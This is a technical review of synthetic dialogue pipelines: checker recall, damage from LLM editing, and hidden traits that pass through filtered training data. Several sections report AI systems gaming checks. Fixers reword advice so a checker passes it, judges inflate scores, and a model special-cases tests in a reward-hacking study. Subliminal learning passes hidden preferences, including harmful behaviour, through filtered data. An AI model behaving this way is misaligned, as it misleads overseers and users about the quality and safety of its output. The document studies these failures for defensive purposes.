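A builder can estimate a checker's recall only by having people read some of the drafts it passed. Suppose a checker flags 800 of 10,000 drafts, and reviewers find that 600 of the flagged drafts are faulty. They then read 200 randomly chosen drafts from the 9,200 that passed, and find faults in six. If the same 3% rate holds for all 9,200, the checker missed about 276 faulty drafts, and its recall is about 600 / 876, or 68%.

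The estimate is rough because it depends on only six faults. The 95% confidence interval for the faulty share runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, which puts recall between about 50% and 82%. Even if reviewers read 300 passed drafts and found no faults, the true share could still be as high as 1%, or about 90 missed faults among the 9,200.

Reviewers can find more misses with the same effort by also reading drafts on which several checkers disagreed. Pombal and colleagues found that removing criteria with low agreement between judges reduced self-preference, so disagreement can help identify unclear or unreliable criteria. But it won't reveal faults that every checker misses. Reading only low-confidence drafts has the same weakness, since the LLM judges repeated most of the decision models' confident errors. The random sample therefore needs to include drafts that every checker passed with confidence.

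Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each judge with known correct answers separately for every model it evaluates. An editor therefore needs a new sample when the generator changes, even if the checker stays the same, because the new generator may share more mistakes with the checker than the old one did.

The reviewers also need the source document, the patient's profile and any earlier conversations, because a person who reads only the counsellor's suggestion to phone the client's mother will approve it too.

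## Damage done by editing and by repeated editing

Even when the checker finds a real fault, the fixer can make harmful collateral changes while repairing it.

### Six kinds of damage

Suppose a medical chatbot asks a simulated patient which knee hurts and what might have caused it. The generator drafts this reply:

"Left one. Might be the stairs, dunno. You said it's arthritis, so can I still do me Sunday run?"

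The chatbot has not mentioned arthritis. A careful fixer would remove that claim and leave the rest: "Left one. Might be the stairs, dunno. Can I still do me Sunday run?" The edits below also remove it, but each does some damage:

| Damage | Edited line |
|---|---|
| Changed meaning | "Left one. It's the stairs. Can I still do me Sunday run?" |
| New false detail | "Left one. Might be the stairs at work, dunno. Can I still do me Sunday run?" |
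| Lost content | "Left one. Might be the stairs, dunno." |
| Uniform voice | "It's my left knee. The stairs may be a factor, but I'm not certain. Is it safe to continue my Sunday run?" |
| Needless correction | "Left one. Might be the stairs, dunno. Can I still do my Sunday run?" |
| Stray comment | "Here is the corrected text: Left one. Might be the stairs, dunno. Can I still do me Sunday run?" |

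A checker that looks only for claims the chatbot never made would pass all six. The lost question may matter most in a test, because it could have led the chatbot to give medical advice. Changing "me" to "my" does almost no harm in one line, but making the same correction throughout a dataset would remove a feature of the dialect.

### Stray comments and needless correction

Comments that the editing model adds to the text are the easiest damage to remove. Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025), in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, asked models to correct errors in scanned eighteenth-century English texts. They compared each result with an accurate transcription, character by character. Llama 3.1 70B's raw output scored 53.6% worse than the uncorrected scan, largely because the model added an introduction and a list of its corrections. After a program removed the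 extra text, the output scored 38.7% better than the scan. The same step raised GPT-4o's improvement only from 53.7% to 58.1%.

The program aligned the output with the input and kept everything between the first and last matching characters. This should also work for light edits to dialogue, but a full rewrite may have too little in common with the draft for this method to work. A developer can also have the editing model return the line in its own field, separate from any explanation.

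The models also modernised old spelling, for example by replacing the long "ſ" with "s". Kanerva and colleagues didn't count these changes as errors. If they had, GPT-4o's improvement on the English texts would have fallen from 58.1% to 34.9%, and its small gain on Finnish newspapers would have become a loss. Modern spelling doesn't hurt someone searching an archive, but similar corrections to a simulated patient's speech would change the character.

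Yang and Quan (2024), in *Alirector*, use "overcorrection" to mean changes to text that had no error. They attribute it to generative models' tendency to produce likely wording, and so to replace rare words with common ones. This may also explain why edited characters start to sound alike, since slang, dialect and personal turns of phrase are less common than standard English.

Newer models still overcorrect. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested them on buggy programs for which the smallest possible repair was known. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort produced a working program 82.3% of the time, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 made small edits and still had a high success rate, so a good repair doesn't require a large rewrite. Programmers can run tests to see whether extra changes broke a program, but it is much harder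 to check whether they damaged dialogue.

### Grammar edits that change the argument

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares the edits that models and people made to the same essays. The essays were written in 2021 by 86 university students, who argued for or against self-driving cars and revised their own drafts after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for five kinds of edit: a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar-only correction, a completion and an expansion.

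To measure the change in meaning, they converted each essay to an embedding, reduced the embeddings to the two dimensions along which the essays varied most, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. A longer arrow means a larger change, and arrows pointing the same way mean the essays changed in similar ways.

The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and mostly pointed towards one region, which contained none of the human essays. Completing and expanding the essays caused the largest shifts, but Abdulhai and colleagues also found worrying shifts after minimal and grammar-only edits.

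In one essay, a student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The new wording reverses the comparison, so it no longer supports the conclusion. The edit also removed the student's "perhaps".

An embedding can shift when either style or meaning changes, so the arrows alone don't show how many arguments the models altered. The published examples show that the models did alter some arguments, but not how often. The feedback also covered content, which may have conflicted with the instruction to correct only grammar. That conflict probably doesn't explain the result, because Abdulhai and colleagues report that the feedback made the edited essays less alike.

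The models also made the essays less personal. Even when asked for minimal edits, they reduced pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, whereas the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. A fixer that edited this way would make a simulated patient sound more like a written report.

### Documents after 20 edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how damage accumulates over many edits. Its benchmark covers 52 professional fields and uses real documents, such as accounts, recipes and subtitles. In each test, a model makes an edit and then, in a separate session, is asked to reverse it. A perfect model would restore the original document. For example, the model might split a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merge the files back in date order.

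To score the result, a program extracts the facts from both versions and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

Laban and colleagues ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, with 19 models. These are some of the average scores, where 100 means a perfect match with the original:

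| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The first three models lost 25% on average. Results improved greatly in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so later models may lose less.

A few bad edits caused most of the damage, although the averages suggest a steady decline. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points caused more than 80% of each model's total loss. After 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such round trip. A builder could therefore read a handful of edits, find them all sound, and still have a serious problem.

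#### Deleted or altered

Laban and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss came from deleting content and how much from altering it. They counted the main items in each document, such as ingredients, before and after a round trip. If *c* is the share of items still present, up to a maximum of 1, and *s* is the score from 0 to 1, the loss divides into

(1 − *s*) = (1 − *c*) + (*c* − *s*).

The first term on the right is deletion and the second is alteration. If a recipe with ten ingredients has nine after editing and scores 0.7, the total loss of 0.3 consists of 0.1 from deletion and 0.2 from alteration.

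In the 38 fields where such a count made sense, deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by two weak models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This method may underestimate deletion because it counts an invented ingredient that replaces a missing one as an alteration. When the researchers instead labelled individual failures by type, the models differed less. Deletion made up 28% to 43% of failures, with Opus 4.6 still at the low end and GPT-4o at the high end.

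Checking whether the text has become shorter is therefore less useful with a stronger fixer, because the edited line may have the right length and number of facts but get one of the facts wrong.

### How far this applies to dialogue turns

An editor is unlikely to lose a quarter of a simulated patient's message, because the turns in ToolTurns average about 40 words, while the documents in the main experiment were thousands of tokens long. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 after 20 edits, and documents of about 10,000 tokens scored 59.9.

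The documents also went through many different edits, such as sorting, splitting and converting. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 when it repeated one edit and its reversal ten times, and 66.9 when it made a mixture of edits to the same documents. A fixer that makes one or two small repairs to each turn has an easier job than either of those tasks.

Other findings suggest that dialogue could be harder to edit than the document scores imply. Models did more damage to ordinary prose than to repetitive, highly structured text. The round trips also left out rewriting for style, which many fixers do, because a model can't reliably reverse it.

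The closest evidence for short turns comes from paraphrases of single sentences. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had five models paraphrase scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, then used GPT-5.4 mini to compare how certain the original and the new version sounded. The paraphrases changed the certainty in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it.

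In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the cause. Changing "might be the stairs" to "it's the stairs" removes uncertainty in the same way.

The exact percentages are uncertain because people often disagree about which sentence sounds more certain, although GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual did. A fixer that replaces only the faulty phrase should distort certainty less often than paraphrasing does, because it changes fewer words.

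In ToolTurns, people compared dialogue turns before and after editing and preferred the edited version overall, though not when the checker had flagged verbosity. The results for essays and documents are therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong in editing dialogue than for estimating how often it does. They apply more directly when a fixer rewrites a whole conversation at once, as in EMSDialog.

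### Does repeated editing settle down?

Sometimes the text soon stops changing. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 improve 50 research abstracts ten times each. They measured the edit distance between successive versions as a share of the longer version's length. At the default temperature, the average change after *t* earlier rounds was close to

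0.0585*e*^(−0.923*t*) + 0.007.

This gives changes of about 6.6%, 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% in the first four rounds. The 0.007 represents small wording changes that continue indefinitely. At a temperature of 0, every abstract eventually reached a round that left it unchanged, on average after 2.6 rounds.

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the abstracts. It chose the tenth every time and judged that the meaning had been preserved in all of them. But the sample is small and no people rated the abstracts, so the result could partly reflect a preference that the two models share. A stable text may also still contain an error from the first round. The change in "It's the stairs", for example, would remain after the fixer had no more edits to make.

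Other kinds of repeated rewriting continue to do damage. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that small changes accumulate when models translate a text back and forth. In the radiology test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A likely reason for the difference is that a model asked to improve a text can leave it alone, while a model asked to paraphrase it has to find new words each time. An editor may also keep changing the text if its checker flags something new in every round.

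Lowering the temperature may not help. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* found that it reduced the drift in translation, but Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word worsened the distortion of certainty. A fixer at a low temperature edits more consistently, but it may also make the same mistake every time.

### Editing to please the checker

A loop that edits a draft until the checker passes it selects for text that the checker accepts. The checker makes mistakes, so some versions pass because the edits hid the fault instead of fixing it.

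Suppose a medical chatbot drafts "You should stop taking ibuprofen," and the checker flags it as individual medical advice. The fixer changes it to "It would be best to stop taking ibuprofen," which also fails, and then to "Many people with your symptoms stop taking ibuprofen." The checker passes this version because it looks like general information, but the patient receives much the same advice.

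The same problem affects a loop that keeps the version with the highest score. Suppose each score is the text's true quality plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve. The share of an unusually high score that reflects real quality is, on average,

*σ*_q² / (*σ*_q² + *σ*_e²),

where *σ*_q is the standard deviation of quality and *σ*_e is the standard deviation of the error. If the two are equal, a version that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. If the error varies twice as much as the quality, the real advantage is 0.4 points. A fixer that reads the checker's comments could do worse than this, because it can learn which wording the checker favours.

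#### The essay experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, the same model acted as a judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 and giving feedback, and as an author, revising the essay. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

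The study compared the judge's scores with two other sets of scores. The first came from an "offline" judge, which used the same model and criteria but was given one essay at a time, without the earlier conversation. Its scores had no effect on the revisions. The second came from human raters, all with a background in the humanities, who also scored each essay separately. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

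With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The offline judge's scores remained close to the human ones, so the model could still score the essays fairly well, and taking part in the loop seems to have inflated its scores.

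People agreed with the judge that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or eventually fell. This suggests that a revision loop is safer for fixing specific faults, such as a repeated sentence, than for improving broad qualities such as realism.

The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Human scores were lower than the judge's in the middle rounds but rose later. These results suggest stronger models are less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

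The author and judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds. When GPT-3.5 saw the same number in both roles, its scores as judge moved away from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, but each setting had only 23 sets of revisions, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

#### Later evidence

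Newer studies have found similar behaviour in other kinds of loop. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program repeatedly changed a model's instructions to raise the score from an LLM judge. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the program made the model begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them, which raised the score but added nothing to the explanation.

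*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that models trained against an LLM judge learned to produce plausible wrong answers. Using stronger judges or combining several didn't solve the problem. But when the judge had to write its own answer before seeing the model's, its acceptance rate for wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. These results come from training, which puts much more pressure on the judge than a few rounds of editing.

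Repeated revision can improve a model's answers. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), small models kept correcting wrong answers to maths problems over several rounds and spoiled few correct ones. The researchers could check the answers against known solutions, but a line of dialogue has no single correct version.

Whether editing improves an answer also depends on the quality of the criticism. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports that several models improved their answers when they used criticism from its judge model, while criticism from a weaker judge often made the answers worse.

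The audits in Petri scored as more realistic over as many as sixteen rounds, but copies of the target model both criticised the messages and scored the results. Some of the gain may therefore reflect changes that raised the score without making the audits more realistic. Human ratings of the first and last versions, using Pan and colleagues' method, would help show how much of the gain is real.

### Limiting the damage

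The simplest safeguard is to edit fewer lines. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) recommends revising an answer only when its estimated quality is below a usable standard. Experts in that study often thought their favourite answers still needed work, but when the favourite was an unedited answer, they judged that it needed none in 42% of cases. For dialogue, a builder could have the checker report how serious each fault is and ignore the minor ones.

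#### A cap on rounds

Capping the number of editing rounds limits both the damage and the opportunities to edit merely to raise the score. Most of the changes to Wu and colleagues' abstracts came in the first few rounds. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), ordinary critics brought little improvement after the second round, while a specially trained one kept helping through the third. Two or three rounds therefore seem a sensible starting point for most dialogue, though EMSDialog allows five for whole conversations.

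Wu and colleagues suggest another stopping rule, which ends the loop when two successive rounds each change less than 2% of the text and less than 3% of the word count. This saves model calls, but small changes don't show that the final version is good.

#### Keeping the draft unless the edit wins

CoRPS-Dial keeps the draft unless the edited line scores higher. Suppose that out of 100 edits, 70 improve the line, 20 damage it and 10 make no difference. A judge that chooses correctly 80% of the time would accept 56 of the improvements and 4 of the damaging edits. The program would lose 14 improvements and avoid 16 damaging edits, which is worthwhile if a damaged line does more harm than the original fault.

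The judge must check for lost or altered content as well as style, or it will tend to choose the more polished version. Belem and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the texts in opposite orders, and treated contradictory answers as a tie. A developer could do the same and keep the original draft when there is a tie. If the draft contains something forbidden, such as medical advice, the program needs a fixed safe reply to use instead.

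#### Editing only the flagged words

The student essays showed that asking a model to make minimal changes doesn't guarantee small edits, and giving it editing tools doesn't either. In the document tests, GPT-5.4 could use tools to change part of a file, but it often wrote out the whole file anyway, and its final score was slightly lower with the tools than without them (68.3 compared with 71.5).

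A program can enforce the limit. The checker marks the faulty words, the fixer returns a replacement for those words alone, and ordinary code inserts it into the draft. In the knee example, the checker would mark "You said it's arthritis, so can I", and the fixer would return "Can I". The fixer can't change anything outside the marked words, so "dunno" and "me Sunday run" stay as written.

This is probably the best protection against unintended changes when the fault is in one place. If the draft leaves something out, the checker has to mark where the new words should go. The replacement can contain a new mistake, so the program still needs to check it in context.

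For larger rewrites, a second pass can compare the draft with the edited version and restore anything that didn't need to change. Yang and Quan trained models to do this for Chinese grammar correction, and it made the corrections more accurate. Their 2024 models worked on written sentences, so a builder would need to test the method on dialogue.

#### A separate judge for the final score

The score used to stop the editing loop shouldn't also be used as evidence that the editing worked. Pan and colleagues' offline judge shows that a fresh call to the same model can be more reliable than the judge inside the loop, as long as it doesn't see the earlier rounds. A different model would also share fewer preferences with the fixer. The final judge's comments must not go back to the fixer, because the fixer could then adapt its edits to that judge's scoring too.

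Even an independent judge can miss changes in content. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well edited documents matched the originals, then compared its ratings with those from their specialised programs. On the harder cases, where the two documents had similar lengths, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.47. The LLM judges tended to overrate damaged documents that still looked like the originals.

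One possible improvement is to have the judge list the facts, requests and expressions of doubt in the draft before it reads the edited version. This borrows the idea of making a judge commit to an answer first, but nobody seems to have tested it on edited dialogue.

A builder should also compare the judge with human ratings on new examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the judge matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to adjust its prompt, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

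## What a model still learns from filtered dialogue

A filter judges one text at a time, so it can miss patterns across the dataset that a model learns in training. Suppose a generator playing a counsellor suggests exercise in 12% of sessions, and good human counsellors do so in 10%. No single suggestion is a fault, so even a perfect checker would pass them all. About 1,200 of every 10,000 sessions would then include the suggestion, instead of 1,000. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 60, and a model trained on these sessions will tend to learn the higher rate.

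A builder who suspects this habit can count how often it occurs. Patterns that nobody thinks to count are harder to deal with, and some have no visible meaning.

### Training on dialogue that people edited

Editing the training data seems to improve the trained model modestly. For *Fine-tuning with HED-IT*, Occhipinti, Marchi and colleagues (2024) collected 9,301 Italian dialogues. Some came from film scripts, some were film dialogues that ChatGPT had rewritten, and ChatGPT wrote the rest. Two native speakers edited or deleted them, leaving 7,197. In ChatGPT's dialogues, they mainly cut repetition, stock endings, and constant thanks and agreement.

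The team then trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on equal numbers of edited and unedited dialogues. People rated the dialogues that the trained models wrote on two five-point scales. In each cell, the first figure is for unedited training data and the second for edited data:

| Model size | Perplexity | Seems machine-written | Understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 14.0 → 11.6 | 4.24 → 4.14 | 2.99 → 2.98 |
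| 6.9 billion | 13.1 → 10.5 | 4.04 → 3.89 | 3.43 → 3.38 |
| 12 billion | 11.7 → 11.0 | 4.08 → 3.93 | 3.45 → 3.49 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next turn. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that editing matters most for small models, because the largest model's perplexity fell least. The human ratings don't support this. Raters found the dialogues less machine-written by 0.10 points for the smallest model and by 0.15 for each of the other two. The perplexities are also hard to compare, because the team tested each model on its own kind of data, and edited dialogue may be easier to predict.

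Models trained on unedited data did slightly better on another measure, the share of words they predicted correctly. The researchers suspected that ChatGPT's polite endings were easy to predict. When they left out the last 30% of each test dialogue, the gap almost disappeared, so the models had scored higher because they had learned one of the faults that the editors removed.

The trained models showed only part of the improvement that the editors made to the dialogues. Editing lowered the "machine-written" rating of ChatGPT's dialogues by 0.42 points, about three or four times as much as it lowered the ratings of the trained models' dialogues. The comparison also reflects both rewriting and deletion, since the editors deleted dialogues that made up 17% of the unedited training set.

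### Training on dialogue that a model edited

For a language model as the editor, the best evidence comes from Ge and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict a patient's diagnosis as an ambulance conversation unfolds, then tested it on 60 real conversations:

| Training data | Final diagnosis correct | Changes of diagnosis that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations only | 67.2% | 58.3% |
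| Synthetic, from a single model with an example and rules | 75.9% | 42.5% |
| EMSDialog | 78.9% | 34.8% |
| EMSDialog and real conversations | 83.6% | 32.0% |

The accuracy gap between the two synthetic datasets is only about two conversations out of 60, although the figures are averages over several training runs. The gain in stability is larger.

Ge and colleagues also trained models on data from partial versions of the pipeline. The version with the checkers gave the best results, while adding the refiner left performance about the same. This makes sense because diagnosis depends on the facts in a conversation. A model that learns to chat might benefit more from the refiner's natural wording.

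*ToolWeave* (2026) reports that post-processing synthetic tool-use dialogues had a larger effect, raising the trained model's multi-turn test accuracy by 6.26 percentage points. But that step inserted patterns meant to make the model more robust, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of repairing faults.

### Subliminal learning

These gains don't mean that filtering removes the generator's influence. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can acquire a trait from text that has no apparent connection to it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarise the original experiment, which worked like this:

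1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls."
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait.
4. A "student", which is the same original model without the instruction, trains on the remaining numbers.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

Students of the teacher that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Teachers that had learned broadly harmful behaviour also passed it on to their students through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

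The effect is most reliable when the teacher and student start from the same model. They can still differ, since the teacher's trait can come from extra training or just from an instruction.

#### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. They first measured how the instruction shifts the teacher:

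*v* = E[*h*(trait instruction, *x*) − *h*(neutral instruction, *x*)].

Here *h* is the model's activations, *x* is a prompt and E is the average over many prompts. They then measured how training had shifted the student's activations, using a neutral instruction both times. The student's shift pointed in much the same direction as the teacher's. For a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the shift's cosine similarity with *v* was only about 0.1.

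A shift in the teacher model's activations towards cats makes it talk more about cats, but also slightly changes which digits it writes. Training a student model to reproduce those digits shifts its activations the same way, so the student also picks up the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing, almost none of the preference transferred. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour.

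Under this explanation, a shared starting model matters because another model represents cats differently, so the same digits don't push it towards them. The explanation also helps predict which traits will transfer. Adding the corresponding shift directly to Qwen's activations didn't make it favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and training on numbers didn't pass on those preferences either.

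#### Replications and limits

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the main result but finds no effect in one model, Ministral. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new tasks. In one, summarising text, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to more complex behaviour, including better letter counting, but finds that the effect depends heavily on the exact setup.

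Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, make the strongest case that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap training method that leaves a model's original weights *W*₀ alone and learns a small addition to them:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α* / *r*)*BA*.

*B* and *A* are narrow matrices, *α* sets the size of the addition, and the rank *r* sets how many numbers the method can adjust. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

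Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before training, and afterwards in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Training all the weights produced no subliminal effect across the animals they tested.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The 50.4% came from testing Qwen with the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%.

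These limits may not protect people who build dialogue systems. The models trained on HED-IT and EMSDialog used forms of LoRA, and a company's chatbot may well have the same system prompt in training and in use. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT models they trained through a service from OpenAI, which doesn't disclose the training method.

#### Whether paraphrasing stops it

If word choice carries the trait, rewriting every line might remove it. Gisler and colleagues tested whether a paraphrase can also carry a trait. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then asked it to paraphrase ordinary sentences about subjects such as microscopes. One LLM judge removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases it rechecked.

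Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples, chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often than a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effects for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the effect for owls could have been due to chance.

The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults, such as a sentence calling a dolphin's bloated appearance displeasing. The student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often, and the equivalent figure for eagles was 12.8. No human checked the paraphrases for subtle differences in meaning, but the second judge found a softened or reversed insult in fewer than 0.5% of them.

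A fixer also writes training text, so its word choices could pass its own traits to the model being trained, even if every rewrite preserves the draft's meaning. The risk is probably greatest when the two share a starting model.

Rewriting with a different model isn't a reliable solution. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden preference could survive even when another model rewrote every answer, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well as its data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as they often do in dialogue datasets. In most editing pipelines, the second model also leaves many turns untouched, so the generator's wording remains in those turns.

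#### A judge's scores can carry a trait too

A checker that only scores drafts adds no words, but it can still pass a preference to a model trained on its scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained models to earn higher scores from an LLM judge that had a hidden preference. The preference reached the trained models through the scores alone. Transfer disappeared when they removed the difference between this judge's scores and another judge's. They detected no transfer when they built the judge's preference on a different model.

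The finding applies most directly to systems such as AnthroDial, which uses a judge's scores as rewards. It doesn't show whether a preference also transfers when a pipeline uses the scores only to choose which drafts to keep.

### Good answers with bad reasoning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that shows no visible sign of it. A filter that checks only the final answer can also miss visible signs in the rest of the text.

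In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of them wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write an exception for the wrong case.

The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. With this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time.
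2. They sampled ten answers per problem and selected honest ones. An LLM judge checked for cheating, and a researcher also read many of the answers and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed.
3. They deleted the instruction to cheat from the prompts.
4. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the edited prompts and the honest answers, then gave it new problems of the same kind.

After training, the model cheated significantly more often. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same honest answers reduced cheating.

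The likely cause is the reasoning before each answer. The final code contained no cheating, but half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. In one passage, the model considered building a workaround for the wrong test before choosing the correct solution. With the instruction removed, the model learned to think about the tests without being told to, which sometimes led it to cheat.

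Hidden signals can't fully explain the result, though they may have contributed. The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both of which had cheated a lot before this training. In every model, though, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in.

The training set had only 146 examples, and the researchers confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They didn't train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of the cause. They also say the effect almost certainly isn't why leading models cheat today.

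A similar problem could arise in dialogue. Suppose a generator playing a salesperson is told to do whatever it takes to close the sale. The builder keeps only the honest conversations and deletes the instructions before training. The salesperson in those conversations never lies, but may still return to the sale whenever the customer hesitates, and the trained model could learn to apply this pressure by default.

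Any reasoning that stays in the training data also needs checking. The counselling data from Chen and colleagues, for example, includes a written rationale for each reply. A checker that reads only the replies could miss a manipulative plan behind a kind sentence.

The same effect can be useful in reverse. Azarbal and others later generated answers with prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained a model on those answers paired with more tolerant prompts. They wanted the model to behave well even when its instructions left room to misbehave.

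### Which results come from conversations

The experiments differ in how closely their training data resembles dialogue:

| Work | Training data |
|---|---|
| Occhipinti and colleagues | Conversations between two speakers |
| Ge and colleagues | Ambulance conversations with several speakers |
| Cloud and colleagues | Number sequences, code and worked maths problems |
| Gisler and colleagues | Paraphrases of single sentences |
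| Draganov and colleagues | Single answers to general requests |
| Azarbal and colleagues | Code with written reasoning |

The evidence that editing helps comes from conversations, while the evidence for hidden transfer comes from shorter, simpler exchanges. It's reasonable to expect some hidden transfer from dialogue too, since the paraphrases show that ordinary sentences can carry a preference, but the amount is uncertain. Conversations give the generator more freedom in wording than number sequences do, which could strengthen the signal, but a dataset with several generators and fixers may contain a weaker signal from each.

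### Testing the trained model

Checks on the text can find invented facts, private details and habits that someone has decided to count. To find out whether the model has acquired a preference or behaves differently under pressure, the builder has to test it after training. For the salesperson, the test might use customers who hesitate, refuse or ask for time to think.

Training can change a model's answers even when the data carries no trait. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 nano chose dolphins 31.8% of the time before training and 34.4% after training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of insults to dolphins. Comparing the salesperson model with a control trained on dialogue from a neutral generator would separate the effect of the sales instructions from that of training in general.

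The wolf experiment shows that a trait can be strong with one system prompt and barely noticeable with another. The builder should therefore test the model with the system prompt customers will get, and also with the one used in training if it is different.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up a trait related to its teacher's more strongly than the teacher's own trait. The experiments included preferences for 30 colours. A builder worried about pushy sales talk should perhaps also test for flattery and false urgency.

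Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, measured traits throughout training and found that they could rise sharply and then fade. A builder who tests the final version but releases an earlier one, because it scored better on the main task, could miss a trait that the released version has. Testing the released version reduces that risk.

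Detecting a small change in behaviour takes many answers. If a behaviour rises from 10% to 12%, comparing 200 answers from each model gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the rise would be easy to miss. With 2,000 answers from each, the standard error is about 1 point. The questions also need to vary, because repeated answers to the same few questions provide less information.

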